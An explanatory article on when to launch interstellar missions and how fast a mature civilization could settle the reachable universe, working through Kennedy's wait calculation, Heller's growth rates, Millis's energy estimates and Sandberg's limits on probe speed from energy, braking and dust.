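# When to launch a starship and how fast the universe could be settled

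## The problem of the overtaken starship

Journeys between stars take so long that engines may improve a good deal while a ship is under way. A crew that leaves later in a better ship may then arrive first, which makes it hard to choose a launch date. Science fiction writers had recognized this problem by the 1940s.

The best-known case is A. E. van Vogt's short story "Far Centaurus", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in January 1944. Four friends set out on a five-hundred-year voyage to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun. A drug keeps them asleep for decades at a time, but its inventor, one of the four, dies of his first dose. According to Buhlert's summary in *Retro Review*, the other three arrive to find hundreds of radio stations broadcasting from the system, and they are met by a ship that can make the crossing from Earth in three hours. People had settled the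 system long before the crew arrived and had named four planets after them.

Van Vogt's later ships travel faster than light, which known physics does not allow, but slower-than-light ships can also be overtaken. Suppose the first ship takes 500 years, and a century after it leaves engineers can build one twice as fast. The second ship takes 250 years, so it arrives in year 350, 150 years before the first. The physicist Robert Forward gave a more extreme example, which Gregory Matloff, who writes on starflight, recalled in Centauri Dreams' *Remembering ‘Far Centaurus’* (2004). If a thousand-year ship launches today, a ship launched a century from now could fly the same route in a hundred years, and the first crew "will probably have to go through customs" when they arrive.

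A later spacecraft has already overtaken an earlier one on a small scale. NASA launched Pioneer 10 in 1972 and Voyager 1 in 1977. Starr (2026) recounts in *It's Official! Voyager 1 Is The First Spacecraft To Reach One Light-Day* that on 17 February 1998 Voyager 1 passed Pioneer 10's distance from the Sun, at 10.4 billion kilometres, and became the most distant object people have made. Nobody minded, since the two craft were heading in different directions and Pioneer 10 had done its work at Jupiter decades before. Being overtaken would matter much more to colonists who had given up their lives on Earth to be first.

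The prospect of a faster ship may be a reason to wait, but it will be just as good a reason in every later decade for as long as engines keep improving. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, named this the incentive trap, the temptation never to leave because travellers always expect a later and faster ship to arrive first. Kennedy's wait calculation offers a way out by finding the launch date that gives the earliest arrival when attainable speed keeps growing.

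### Present speeds and distances

Alpha Centauri is about 4.3 light years away, and Barnard's Star, the destination in Kennedy's worked example, is about 6. Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres per second, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ of the speed of light, c, according to Heller's *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017). At that speed, the trip to Alpha Centauri would take about 76,000 years and the trip to Barnard's Star about 106,000. The wait calculation starts from a figure of this kind, the current travel time τ0, which is the number of years a trip would take at the speed available today.

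Voyager 1 reached a distance of one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, according to Starr, after 49 years of flight. Alpha Centauri is about 1,570 light-days away, so a probe travelling at the same average speed would take roughly 77,000 years to get there.

Voyager 1 is not heading for either star. NASA expects it to pass within 1.7 light years of a faint star called Gliese 445 in about 40,000 years. It will have travelled only about 2.3 light years by then, and will come that close mainly because the star is moving too.

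Some probes go faster than this, but only near the Sun. Heller lists a planned top speed of 195 kilometres per second for Solar Probe Plus, which later flew as the Parker Solar Probe. A craft gains that speed by falling towards the Sun and loses it again on the way out. Reaching another star depends on the speed left over after escaping the Sun's gravity, and by that measure Voyager 1 is still a fair standard. Forward's thousand-year ship would have to go about 76 times as fast as Voyager 1, at 0.43 percent of c.

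### Growth in speed, and where it stops

Whether waiting makes sense depends on how quickly speeds improve. The usual assumption is exponential growth, meaning that attainable speed rises by the same proportion every year. The motive for it is historical: top speeds have gone from a steam locomotive at walking pace in 1804 to Voyager 1, by way of cars, aircraft and rockets. If v₀ is the speed available today, the speed available after t years is

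v(t) = v₀ · e^(gt) = v₀ · 2^(t/h)

Here g is the growth rate and h is the doubling time, the number of years speed takes to double. Since h = ln 2 / g, growth of 2 percent a year (g = 0.02) doubles speed about every 35 years.

If attainable speed doubles every 35 years, it increases 1,024-fold in 350 years. A civilization limited to Voyager's speed today could then reach nearly 6 percent of c, cutting the trip to Alpha Centauri from 76,000 years to 74. A ship that left today would arrive more than 75,000 years after one that left 350 years from now. Calculations like this make the incentive trap compelling, but they hold only if growth continues.

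It cannot continue for ever. Nothing with mass can reach c, so a ship that already travels at half the speed of light can never double its speed again, as Heller points out. The energy behind the ship can go on doubling, but it buys less and less. To see how much less one needs the Lorentz factor, γ, which physicists define as

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

It equals 1 for a ship at rest and grows without limit as v approaches c. A ship of mass m has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where mc² is its mass-energy, the energy it would release if all its matter turned into energy. At low speeds this formula gives nearly the same answer as the schoolbook ½mv², and doubling the speed costs four times the energy. Close to c the price climbs much more steeply:

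| Speed | γ | Kinetic energy ÷ mass-energy | Years to Alpha Centauri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 1.005 | 0.005 | 43 |
| 0.5c | 1.155 | 0.155 | 8.6 |
| 0.866c | 2 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 0.995c | 10 | 9 | 4.3 |

Accelerating a ship to γ = 10 instead of γ = 2 takes nine times as much energy and shortens the trip by less than eight months. Even at γ = 2, each kilogram carries as much kinetic energy as the Three Gorges Dam in China would produce in 46 days at full output, which Heller gives as 22.5 gigawatts.

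The years in the table are measured on Earth. Clocks aboard run slow by the factor γ, so the crew of the γ = 2 ship would age only about two and a half years on the way. This does not affect which ship arrives first.

### What anyone can ever reach

The expansion of the universe does not affect a trip to Alpha Centauri. Gravity holds the Milky Way together and binds it to a few dozen neighbouring galaxies in the Local Group, so distances within the group do not expand. Distances to everything outside the group do, so a remote galaxy gets farther away while a traveller is flying towards it.

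Cosmologists measure such journeys in comoving distance, which is ordinary distance with the expansion of space divided out. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compares galaxies to marks on a rubber band. The marks move apart as the band stretches, but each can still be identified by its fixed position on the unstretched band. Distant galaxies likewise always keep nearly the same comoving positions, while a traveller moving at a constant speed covers less comoving distance each year as space expands. Light crosses one light year of ordinary distance every year, but once space has stretched to twice its present scale, that is only half a light year of comoving distance.

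This slowing limits which galaxies light can ever reach because, in the standard model of cosmology, the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If the expansion were decelerating quickly enough, light would eventually reach any given galaxy. In the long run, distances between unbound galaxies will double about every 12 billion years. Suppose they already doubled at exactly that rate. A light signal sent today would cross about 8.7 billion light years of comoving distance in its first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, then a quarter as much, and so on. Its total would never exceed about 17.3 billion light years. The true limit is a little smaller because space is currently expanding at a somewhat higher proportional rate.

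Ord calculates that a light signal sent from here now could eventually reach anything currently within 16.5 billion light years, and proposes calling this region the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies. (The calculation gives 17.5 billion, which Ord rounds up because nobody knows the density of galaxies very precisely.) That is less than 5 percent of the galaxies in the observable universe, whose radius is 46.4 billion light years. People can see galaxies they can never reach because the light arriving from them set out billions of years ago, when there was much less space to cross. A reply sent today would also have to cross the space that has opened up since.

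The limit of 16.5 billion light years is the best current estimate, but it depends on the behaviour of dark energy, the unexplained ingredient that drives the accelerating expansion of the universe. The standard model treats the density of dark energy as constant. Ord notes that a modest departure from this would leave the picture roughly the same, with a finite number of galaxies in reach, as long as the expansion kept accelerating. If the acceleration turned out to be temporary or a measurement error, there could be no limit.

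### Two questions about timing

Kennedy asks when a civilization whose engines are still improving should leave for a particular star. The travellers want to arrive as early as possible, counting from now, so a year spent waiting at home counts the same as a year in flight. Kennedy concludes that if engines improve steadily, one departure date gives an earlier arrival than any other.

In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) asks how a civilization at the end of that growth should settle as much of the universe as possible, as fast as possible. He assumes it has reached technological maturity, a state in which it can do whatever physics allows. He takes this to mean that it can automate anything that happens in nature, and in particular that it can turn mass freely into energy and use the energy to launch probes at close to the speed of light. He rules out faster-than-light travel, partly because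 it would also make time travel possible, and "as early as possible" would then have no clear meaning.

The probes Sandberg has in mind are self-replicating. Each uses material at its destination to build copies of itself and whatever other machinery its makers want, so the home civilization can send one working probe to each galaxy instead of a colony to every star. Sandberg had argued in earlier work with Stuart Armstrong that a small fraction of one solar system's resources would be enough to send such probes to every reachable galaxy. They meant only to show that this was possible, and left open how fast it could be done. In the 2018 report he looks for the limits on speed, which come from the energy supply, the need to brake on arrival, and dust and gas along the way.

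The incentive trap is much weaker for a mature civilization, because it cannot expect a better engine. It may still have reason to delay, for instance to gather more fuel for a faster launch, but it knows what it would gain by waiting. An immature civilization, the case Kennedy considers, has to estimate its future growth rate. Sandberg briefly considers this case too and, citing a later paper by Kennedy, allows that such a civilization may do well to delay.

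Both questions reflect a worry about astronomical waste, the value lost because resources in space go unused while settlement is delayed. Stars burn whether or not anyone collects their light, and each year a few more galaxies permanently leave the affectable universe.

Kennedy's question matters because the waste at a given star ends when somebody arrives there, so the departure date matters only through its effect on the arrival date. A civilization that wanted to avoid waste and launched at once, at Voyager's speed, could leave its target idle for tens of thousands of years longer than one that stayed home to improve its engines. Sandberg's question matters because top speed determines how much there is to lose. A ship that travels at a constant fraction of the speed of light can reach only that fraction of the 16.5 billion light years. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, a civilization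 limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach about 20 million of the 20 billion galaxies.

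## The launch date that no other ship can beat

The wait calculation adds up two stretches of time, the years spent waiting at home and the years spent in flight. If attainable speed grows at the rate g, travel time shrinks at the same rate. A ship that leaves t years from now therefore needs τ0 · e^(−gt) years for the trip, and it arrives after a total of

T(t) = t + τ0 · e^(−gt)

years. Each year of delay adds a year to the first term. It also takes something off the second term, a great deal to begin with and less and less later on. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, which is where the derivative is zero:

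dT/dt = 1 − gτ0 · e^(−gt) = 0

Solving for t gives the best launch date,

t* = ln(gτ0) / g

and putting t* back into the travel time gives a voyage of 1/g years.

The best launch date can also be found without calculus. Suppose a year's delay shortens the voyage by a fraction g. If g is 1 percent, waiting a year takes about ten years off a thousand-year voyage but only six months off a fifty-year one. Waiting therefore brings the arrival forward while the voyage is longer than 1/g years, here a century, and pushes it back once the voyage is shorter. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the same reasoning decades before Kennedy. In *Interstellar Travel with 20th Century Technology* (1977), he called it pointless to start a thousand-year expedition when waiting twenty years would cut the journey to 900 years. He guessed that this would stay true for another century or two.

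The distance to the star affects the wait before launch but not the length of the voyage. If the star is twice as far away, travellers wait one more doubling time, until ships are twice as fast, and then fly for the same 1/g years. The launch speed is therefore g times the distance. With g at 1 percent a year, a ship bound for a star 6 light years away travels at 6 percent of c.

The best launch date does not change as time passes. Travellers who repeat the calculation a century from now, using the ships of their own day, will find that the remaining wait is exactly a hundred years shorter. This is how Kennedy resolves the incentive trap. The prospect of a faster ship is a good reason to stay at home only until t*, because after that no later ship gains enough speed to make up for its later start.

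### The voyage to Barnard's Star

Kennedy's example, which Centauri Dreams quotes, starts with a ship travelling at 150 kilometres per second, roughly ten times as fast as NASA's Pluto probe New Horizons. At that speed, the 6 light years to Barnard's Star take 12,000 years. If speed doubles every century, g is 0.0069 and gτ0 is about 83. The natural logarithm of 83 is 4.42, and dividing that by g gives a wait of 638 years. The voyage then takes 144 years at about 4 percent of c.

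| Launch (years from now) | Voyage (years) | Arrival (years from now) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 200 | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| 400 | 750 | 1,150 |
| 588 | 204 | 792 |
| 638 | 144 | 782 |
| 688 | 102 | 790 |
| 738 | 72 | 810 |

The ship that leaves in year 638 overtakes every ship that left before it. When it arrives, the crew that left in year 400 still has 368 years to go. Ships that leave after year 638 are faster, but the extra wait is longer than the flight time they save. The ship that leaves in year 738 makes the crossing in half the time but arrives 28 years after the 638 ship.

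The curve is very flat near its lowest point. Leaving 50 years too early delays the arrival by about 10 years, and leaving 50 years too late delays it by about 8. Kennedy describes waiting 690 years and flying for 100, which takes only 8 years longer in total than the minimum. A civilization on its own could miss the best launch date by a generation or two and arrive only slightly later.

Kennedy (2013), in *The Wait Calculation*, treats the departure date as a serious risk for colonists, since no international law will operate between the stars and only a precise calculation can keep them clear of predatory competitors. That precision is out of reach because it would require knowing growth rates centuries ahead. His 2006 paper takes a more relaxed view, suggesting that a civilization that can afford several launches could use the spread of arrival times to recruit passengers, who would know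 that others were either waiting at the destination or following close behind. Only colonists who leave on the best date should expect to find an empty system. If those who leave on any other date find it empty, they can conclude that growth at home has slowed or stopped.

Appell (2020), in *Q*, worked the same problem for Proxima Centauri, the nearest of the Alpha Centauri stars, with speed again doubling every century. He assumed a much lower starting speed and found a wait of 852 years before the same 144-year voyage. The formula leaves out the time a ship takes to speed up and slow down, which hardly matters at these speeds because a ship accelerating at one Earth gravity would reach cruising speed in ten days.

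### Why the published figures disagree

Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's summary of his result, that with growth of about 1.4 percent a year, the best plan is to wait about 635 years and then fly for 145. These figures follow if the 1.4 percent is growth in available power. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so speed rises with the square root of power, by 0.7 percent a year, and doubles in a century. The formula then gives a wait of 636 years and a voyage of 144. If speed itself grew by 1.4 percent a year, it would double in 50 years, and the best voyage would last only 72.

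The wait also depends on the starting speed. From 15 kilometres per second, about the speed of New Horizons, the same growth rate gives a wait of 967 years. A starting speed ten times lower adds 331 years to the wait but does not change the length of the voyage.

Heller reads the 1.4 percent as growth in speed and reports that Kennedy's minimum for Barnard's Star lies 712 years after 2006. Kennedy's summary gives a different figure, and the formula does not produce 712 years at 1.4 percent from either starting speed. It does give a 712-year wait at 1 percent growth from 15 kilometres per second, so Heller may have taken the number from a different example. He also attributes to Kennedy a doubling time of 100 years, which by his own conversion formula is 0.7 percent a year, not 1.4.

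| Yearly growth in speed | Starting speed (km/s) | Wait (years) | Voyage to Barnard's Star (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (Kennedy 2006) | 150 | 636 | 144 |
| 0.7% | 15 | 967 | 144 |
| 1% | 15 | 712 | 100 |
| 1.4% | 150 | 368 | 72 |
| 1.4% | 15 | 534 | 72 |
| 4.72% (Heller) | 15 | 187 | 22 |

The starting speed matters much less than the growth rate. With a starting speed of 15 kilometres per second, travellers would wait nearly a thousand years at Kennedy's growth rate but less than two hundred at Heller's.

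### Heller's growth rate

Heller got his 4.72 percent by drawing an exponential curve through two points: Richard Trevithick's steam locomotive of 1804, at about 1 metre per second, and Voyager 1, which he puts at 17,000 metres per second in 2015. Speed doubled 14 times in those 211 years, or once every 15 years. At this rate 1/g is just under 22 years, so a trip to any destination is not worth delaying if it already takes less than about 22 years.

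Since speed cannot keep doubling near c, Heller also works out a relativistic version in which kinetic energy grows instead, fourfold in each doubling time. In terms of the Lorentz factor,

γ(t) = 1 + (γ₀ − 1) · e^(2gt)

where γ₀ is the value for today's best ship. At low speeds this matches the earlier formula. Close to c, extra energy barely shortens the trip, so the best launch date comes a little sooner. For a probe that could reach Alpha Centauri in 100 years with present technology, the simple formula gives a wait of 33.1 years and the relativistic one 32.8. The probe leaves at 19.6 percent of c.

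Heller notes that this threshold agrees with the 20 percent of c proposed by Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push gram-sized probes to Alpha Centauri with a laser on Earth. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because it depends on the assumed growth rate. The threshold is roughly the growth rate g times the distance, and 4.6 percent (the continuous equivalent of 4.72 percent a year) times 4.3 light years is 20 percent of c. With Kennedy's growth rate, the threshold for the same star would be 3 percent of c.

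The best launch speed is higher for farther stars. Once probes can fly at 20 percent of c, Heller would send one to Alpha Centauri immediately, wait 13 years to launch to Sirius at 36 percent, and wait 20 years to launch to Tau Ceti, 11.9 light years away, at 46 percent. The simple formula gives 55 percent for Tau Ceti, so relativity matters here. If Starshot began work within 45 years of his paper and energies kept growing on trend, probes could reach all ten stars on his list within a century.

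All this depends on a curve through two points, and both are questionable. Heller's curve ends with Voyager 1's speed in 2015, but NASA launched the craft in 1977 and it did not get faster in between. Moving that point back to 1977 gives growth of 5.8 percent a year until then and none in the half century since. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Flight* (2025) still ranks Voyager 1 as the fastest object sent into deep space. Had the earlier growth continued, a probe launched in 2026 would leave the solar system at about 270 kilometres per second, almost 16 times as fast as Voyager 1.

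The 1804 locomotive is a poor starting point too. Readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) objected that horses can gallop at 45 miles an hour and that sailing ships also outran the first trains. Starting from a galloping horse lowers the average growth over Heller's 211 years to about 3.2 percent. One reader argued that the whole curve is a mistake because each kind of transport improves quickly and then levels off, and chemical rockets probably already have. If he is right, average growth across trains, aircraft and rockets is a poor guide to the next century, which depends on whether something replaces the rocket.

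Heller does not claim that the growth will continue, and he warns that small changes in the rate have dramatic effects. He defends the fit by showing that changing either speed by a factor of two would shift the doubling time by only about a year. That is a fair check on the two speeds, but it doesn't test whether speed grew exponentially between them.

### Launch dates from energy

In *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions* (2010), Marc Millis of the Tau Zero Foundation, which promotes interstellar flight, asked when humanity would have enough energy for a starship, rather than using speed records. He found that world energy production grew by an average of 1.89 percent a year from 1980 to 2007, with a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. He assumed that the world would give a starship 1.3 millionths of its energy, the same share that the United States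 used to propel the Space Shuttle in the peak year, 1985.

He considered two missions. One is a colony ship for 500 people that escapes the Sun's gravity but has no destination. The other is a ten-tonne probe that flies to Alpha Centauri at 6 percent of c, stops there and gets its data home within 75 years of launch. The dates in brackets are for energy growth one standard deviation above or below the average.

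| Mission | Counting only the ship's kinetic energy | With an advanced rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Colony ship | 2196 (2106 to 4220) | 2482 (2257 to 7571) |
| Probe | 2463 (2247 to 7343) | 2566 (2301 to 8551) |

The colony ship is 2,500 times heavier but can leave sooner, because the probe has to fly more than 400 times as fast and the energy needed rises with the square of speed. The error ranges reach thousands of years, and Millis rounds his dates to the nearest century. He takes some comfort from two older studies, one based on vehicle speeds and one on money, that also put the first mission about two centuries away.

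These are the dates when enough energy becomes available for a mission. Millis did not work out which launch would arrive first, but we can do so with Kennedy's rule. If energy grows by 1.89 percent a year, speed grows by about 0.94 percent, and waiting no longer brings an earlier arrival once a voyage takes less than 107 years. The probe needs only 71 years, so it should leave as soon as it can. At the highest growth rate in Millis's range, the cut-off falls to 56 years. The probe should then wait another 13 years, but it would arrive less than two years earlier.

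Kennedy and Millis both tie starships to the growth of the wider economy. Over the 27 years in Millis's data, world energy production rose by about two thirds, so by the square-root rule, top speeds should have risen by nearly 30 percent. Yet New Horizons, which left Earth in 2006, will never go as fast as Voyager 1. Space agencies weren't trying to set records, so perhaps they could have gone faster, but top speeds evidently don't rise just because energy production does.

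Millis calls the incentive trap the incessant obsolescence postulate, and he thinks it matters only to people who want to arrive first. A faster ship behind them does no harm to people who want to leave Earth as early as possible, or to keep humanity alive somewhere else in case Earth becomes uninhabitable. Being overtaken also doesn't matter to a colony ship that has no destination. If the aim is to stimulate new technology, Millis would launch soon and often. He adds that overtaking would stop being a worry if people lived much longer, if astronomers found a much closer target, or if progress slowed down.

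### Breakthrough Starshot on hold

Heller's hopes for this century depended on Starshot, which planned to launch around 2040. On his own trend line, ships would not reach 20 percent of the speed of light until 2191.

The project has since stalled. Its executive director, Pete Worden, says in Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* that he has put it on hold and is trying to pass parts of it to others. The magazine's newsletter, *Today in Science* (2025), reports that the promised $100 million never came. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose research inspired much of the plan, counted about $4.5 million across some 30 contracts.

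Benford (2026) argues in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* that the project did not fail. Its first phase was meant to find out whether anything ruled out beam-driven flight and whether the problems had credible solutions, and he says it did that before the pause in 2024. He may well be right about the engineering, but the wait calculation depends only on attainable speed, and a successful study does not by itself provide a faster probe. Even a working Starshot would have fit Kennedy's problem poorly, because its ten-gram sails would fly past Alpha Centauri with no way to stop and nobody on board to settle there.

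### If everybody waits

The wait calculation assumes that growth continues while travellers stay at home. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that engines improve only because people build the slower ones first. In 1982 he had run a computation for a year on a $100,000 machine, and a $400 home computer could later do the same job in under two hours. Waiting would have worked for him only because other people kept buying computers, but if all of humanity waits for a better starship, nobody will develop it.

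Kennedy said in the discussion that almost everyone had missed the point. For any steady pattern of growth, including accelerating growth, one can calculate which departure date gives the earliest arrival, and groups competing for the same world would need to know it. He was not saying that Columbus should have stayed in port until the jet liner was invented. He added that innovations are a product of overall growth, not separate from it.

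This does not fully answer the objection. A growing economy may supply the energy for a starship, but some starship engines have no other use. The reader's example was a ship driven by nuclear bombs exploding behind it, a technology nobody will perfect for domestic purposes.

A better answer is that the formula still allows flights to nearby targets. The required launch speed is proportional to distance, so ships should leave for nearby targets long before they leave for the stars. Several readers suggested a mission to the region about 550 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, where the Sun's gravity focuses light and could serve as a telescope lens. At Voyager's speed that trip takes about 150 years. If speed doubles every century, the best time to launch is when the trip would take 144 years, which is less than ten years away. A civilization that followed the rule would send ships to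 steadily more distant targets and learn from each mission.

Kennedy bases his faith in growth on history. Centauri Dreams' *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006) summarizes his argument that even the Black Death slowed growth only temporarily. The plague killed perhaps a third of Europe's people, and the population did not recover until about 1600. Yet some 150 years after the plague, Europeans had reached America and were trading with India and China. Paul Gilster, who runs the site and trained as a medievalist, found this optimism hard to accept. The history suggests that economies recover, but it is weaker evidence that spacecraft will get steadily faster, because their speed has not increased since the 1970s despite decades of economic growth.

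Kennedy thinks it is irrational to wait past the best date in the hope of a sudden breakthrough. He argues that overall growth is the sum of many sectors, so a discovery in one of them is unlikely to lift the total far above its trend. Heller's data weaken this argument, since they show jumps whenever a new kind of vehicle was introduced. Even so, a jump is worth waiting for only if it comes early enough to make up for the delay. Suppose the Barnard's Star crew, facing a 144-year flight, hopes for an engine that reaches 20 percent of c and makes the trip in 30 years. Waiting would get them there sooner only if that engine were ready within 114 years.

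Growth may also stop before the best launch date arrives. Suppose speeds in Kennedy's example level off in year 300, when the voyage takes 1,500 years. A ship that leaves that year arrives in year 1800, while one that waits until year 638, as originally planned, arrives in 2138. Kennedy says that leaving earlier may be better if growth rates change. But a permanent halt is hard to tell from a lull between technologies, and the fifty years that Voyager's record has stood could be either.

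## How fast a mature civilization could spread

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send a self-replicating probe to every galaxy within reach. If the probes brake with fusion rockets, launching them all would take about as much energy as the Sun emits in six hours.

Collecting that much sunlight takes far longer than using it. The plan is to dismantle Mercury and turn half of it into a swarm of mirrors and collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface, and each new batch of collectors powers more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector and that only a tenth of the power goes into lifting material off the planet. Even so, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four. In a later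 talk, *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong (2018) said the main assumption is that the machines can build more of themselves without help. If they can, inefficiency adds only a few cycles, but otherwise a planet can't be dismantled in any reasonable time.

The part of the probe that copies itself, the replicator, weighs 30 grams. That figure is extrapolated from nature, where an acorn weighing as little as a gram grows into a tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. Fixed launchers such as coilguns or lasers accelerate the probe, so it carries fuel only for braking, and the type of brake determines how fast it can travel.

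| Brakes | Launch speed | Probe mass | Farthest target (billion light years) | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Sun's output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The times account for collectors that lose two thirds of the sunlight and launchers that lose half of the rest. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies.

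Six hours of sunlight would supply the energy for the fusion launch, but the launch itself could take longer. Firing the whole fleet in six hours would mean launching 70,000 fifteen-tonne probes every second. Even over a year, the rate would be 48 a second, and Armstrong and Sandberg do not design a launcher that could achieve it. The energy needed also depends on the replicator's mass. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design with very cautious assumptions. With replicators that heavy, the fusion launch would need 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still very short compared with a voyage of billions of years.

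### Turning mass into speed

In his 2018 report, Sandberg assumes that the civilization can convert mass into energy perfectly and aim at distant targets with only small corrections on the way, and that nobody can seize resources once someone else has claimed them. He also assumes that probes are made of ordinary molecular matter. If sturdier materials are possible, his limits from dust and radiation no longer apply.

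Suppose the civilization makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and uses the rest as fuel for the launch. Each kilogram of probe then gets the energy of (1 − f)/f kilograms of fuel. Since a probe's kinetic energy is (γ − 1) times its mass-energy,

γ − 1 = (1 − f)/f, so γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²)

If half the mass is used as fuel (f = 0.5), the probes reach γ = 2, or 0.866c. Using only 1 percent as fuel still gives 0.14c. Using 90 percent gives 0.995c, but leaves only a fifth as much mass for probes as an even split.

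A civilization that wants to settle a whole sphere can do better than launching every probe at the same speed. Sandberg's aim is to make the last arrival as early as possible. Energy that gets a probe to a nearby target ahead of the others would be better spent on a distant one, so in the best plan all the probes arrive together. If space did not expand, each probe's speed would be proportional to the distance of its target, with those bound for the edge travelling at almost c and those going halfway at half of c. Averaged over the sphere, the Lorentz factor is

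3 ∫₀¹ x²/√(1 − x²) dx = 3π/4 ≈ 2.36

where x is distance as a fraction of the radius. The integral is finite, even though γ has no limit at the edge, because very few targets lie close enough to the edge to need an extreme speed. The fraction of the mass that can go into probes is therefore f = 4/(3π), or about 0.42.

Sandberg reports 0.2694 and an average γ of 3.7 because he drops a factor of one half when solving his equation. With the correct value, the same resources would be enough to launch nearly 60 percent more probes.

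He makes another error in the same direction when he divides the mass-energy of one solar system among the 10²² stars of the reachable universe. He gives 5.4 million kilograms of probe per star, but his inputs give 54 million. Correcting the Lorentz factor as well raises this to about 84 million kilograms, about 16 times his published figure. This strengthens his claim that one solar system could supply the whole expansion, though the civilization would have to use up the Sun.

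### The cost of stopping

Stopping is harder than starting because a rocket has to slow down all the fuel it has not burned yet. To stop from speed v with an exhaust speed of u, a probe must start with a mass of

m = m_payload · e^((c/u) · artanh(v/c))

The best conceivable rocket turns all its fuel into light, which gives it an exhaust speed of c. Sandberg gives an exhaust speed of 0.119c for a fusion rocket. The table shows how many kilograms each rocket must launch for every kilogram it delivers. It also shows the heat from interstellar gas, which matters later.

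| γ | Speed | Probe mass per kg delivered, perfect rocket | Probe mass per kg delivered, fusion | Heating by gas (kW per m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.866c | 3.7 kg | 64 tonnes | 46 |
| 3 | 0.943c | 5.8 kg | 2,700 tonnes | 150 |
| 10 | 0.995c | 19.9 kg | 84 million tonnes | 2,400 |

With a perfect rocket, going from γ = 2 to γ = 10 multiplies the braking mass by about five, on top of the ninefold rise in launch energy. On a trip of a million light years, the faster probe arrives 150,000 years earlier. With fusion brakes, γ = 10 is hopeless, and even γ = 2 needs a two-tonne probe to deliver a 30-gram replicator.

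The fusion figures depend heavily on the exhaust speed, since it appears in the exponent. In 2013 Armstrong and Sandberg used 0.084c, which raises the multiplier at γ = 2 from 64,000 to about 6 million. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) reports even lower speeds for engineers' designs, with 0.033c for Daedalus, a fusion rocket that the British Interplanetary Society designed in the 1970s, and 0.05c for a more recent concept. At 0.05c the multiplier is about 270 billion. Neither engine exists, and laser fusion experiments have released only about one ten-thousandth of the energy per fuel pellet that Daedalus would need. A mature civilization could presumably do better, but a fast expansion with fusion brakes needs engines close to the best that physics allows.

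A mature civilization might avoid rockets by braking with a gun, an idea Armstrong credits to the engineer Eric Drexler. The arriving craft fires the replicator backwards, or releases it on a sail and pushes it back with a laser, while the gun or laser and its fuel fly on. Only the replicator has to slow down, so the fuel needed no longer grows exponentially with the craft's speed.

Another way to brake is with a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose magnetic field drags on the thin gas between the stars, so the craft needs no braking fuel. Bailer-Jones finds that such a sail could slow a ship considerably, but it would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes even if made of materials that do not exist yet. A sail that heavy might suit the 500-tonne replicator but not the 30-gram one.

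### Dust and gas

At these speeds a speck of dust hits like a bomb. Sandberg sets the limit where the energy of the impact would break every chemical bond in the probe. For diamond, which is about as strong as molecular matter gets, that takes k = 66 megajoules per kilogram. A probe of mass m can then survive a grain of mass m_dust up to

γ = 1 + km/(m_dust c²)

Pulling apart a 0.1-kilogram probe takes 6.6 million joules. A grain of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ kilograms, about a tenth of a millimetre across, has a mass-energy of 225 million joules, so a collision with it would supply enough kinetic energy to destroy the probe at γ = 1.029, or 0.24c. That limit is far below the speeds in the 2013 plan.

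Grains that large are rare. Typical interstellar dust is less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across and weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. By the same formula, the same probe could survive hitting a grain of that size at a γ of up to about 73,000. Braking fuel also helps by making the probe heavier. The two-tonne fusion probe could survive even the large grain at any speed in the table, although the formula overstates its durability by assuming that the damage spreads evenly through the whole craft.

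The main uncertainty is how many large dust grains there are. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, found that a grain 15 thousandths of a millimetre in radius could destroy a one-gram craft at 0.2c, but that the craft would almost certainly never meet one. It would have to sweep up 10⁶⁸ hydrogen atoms per square centimetre before such a collision became likely, and there are only about 10¹⁸ on the way to Alpha Centauri. But that margin comes from a dust model in which the number of grains falls off exponentially above a certain size. Sandberg cites newer results suggesting there may be more large grains than such models allow. He thinks they would be a hazard between stars only if a sizeable share of the dust's mass were in grains of around a tenth of a millimetre or smaller.

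If a probe has cross-section σ and travels a distance L through dangerous grains of number density ρ, one in every e^(σLρ) probes gets through. A few spares are enough when the exponent is small, but the number needed grows exponentially and becomes impractical when it is large. For the farthest galaxies at 0.99c, Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that one probe in 31 would survive, which they rounded up to 40 probes per galaxy. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, each of those galaxies would need nearly 10¹⁵ probes.

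Their warning that dust ten times denser would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group seems too pessimistic. By their own formula, more than a third of the probes would still survive a trip of 380 million light years, far beyond the group.

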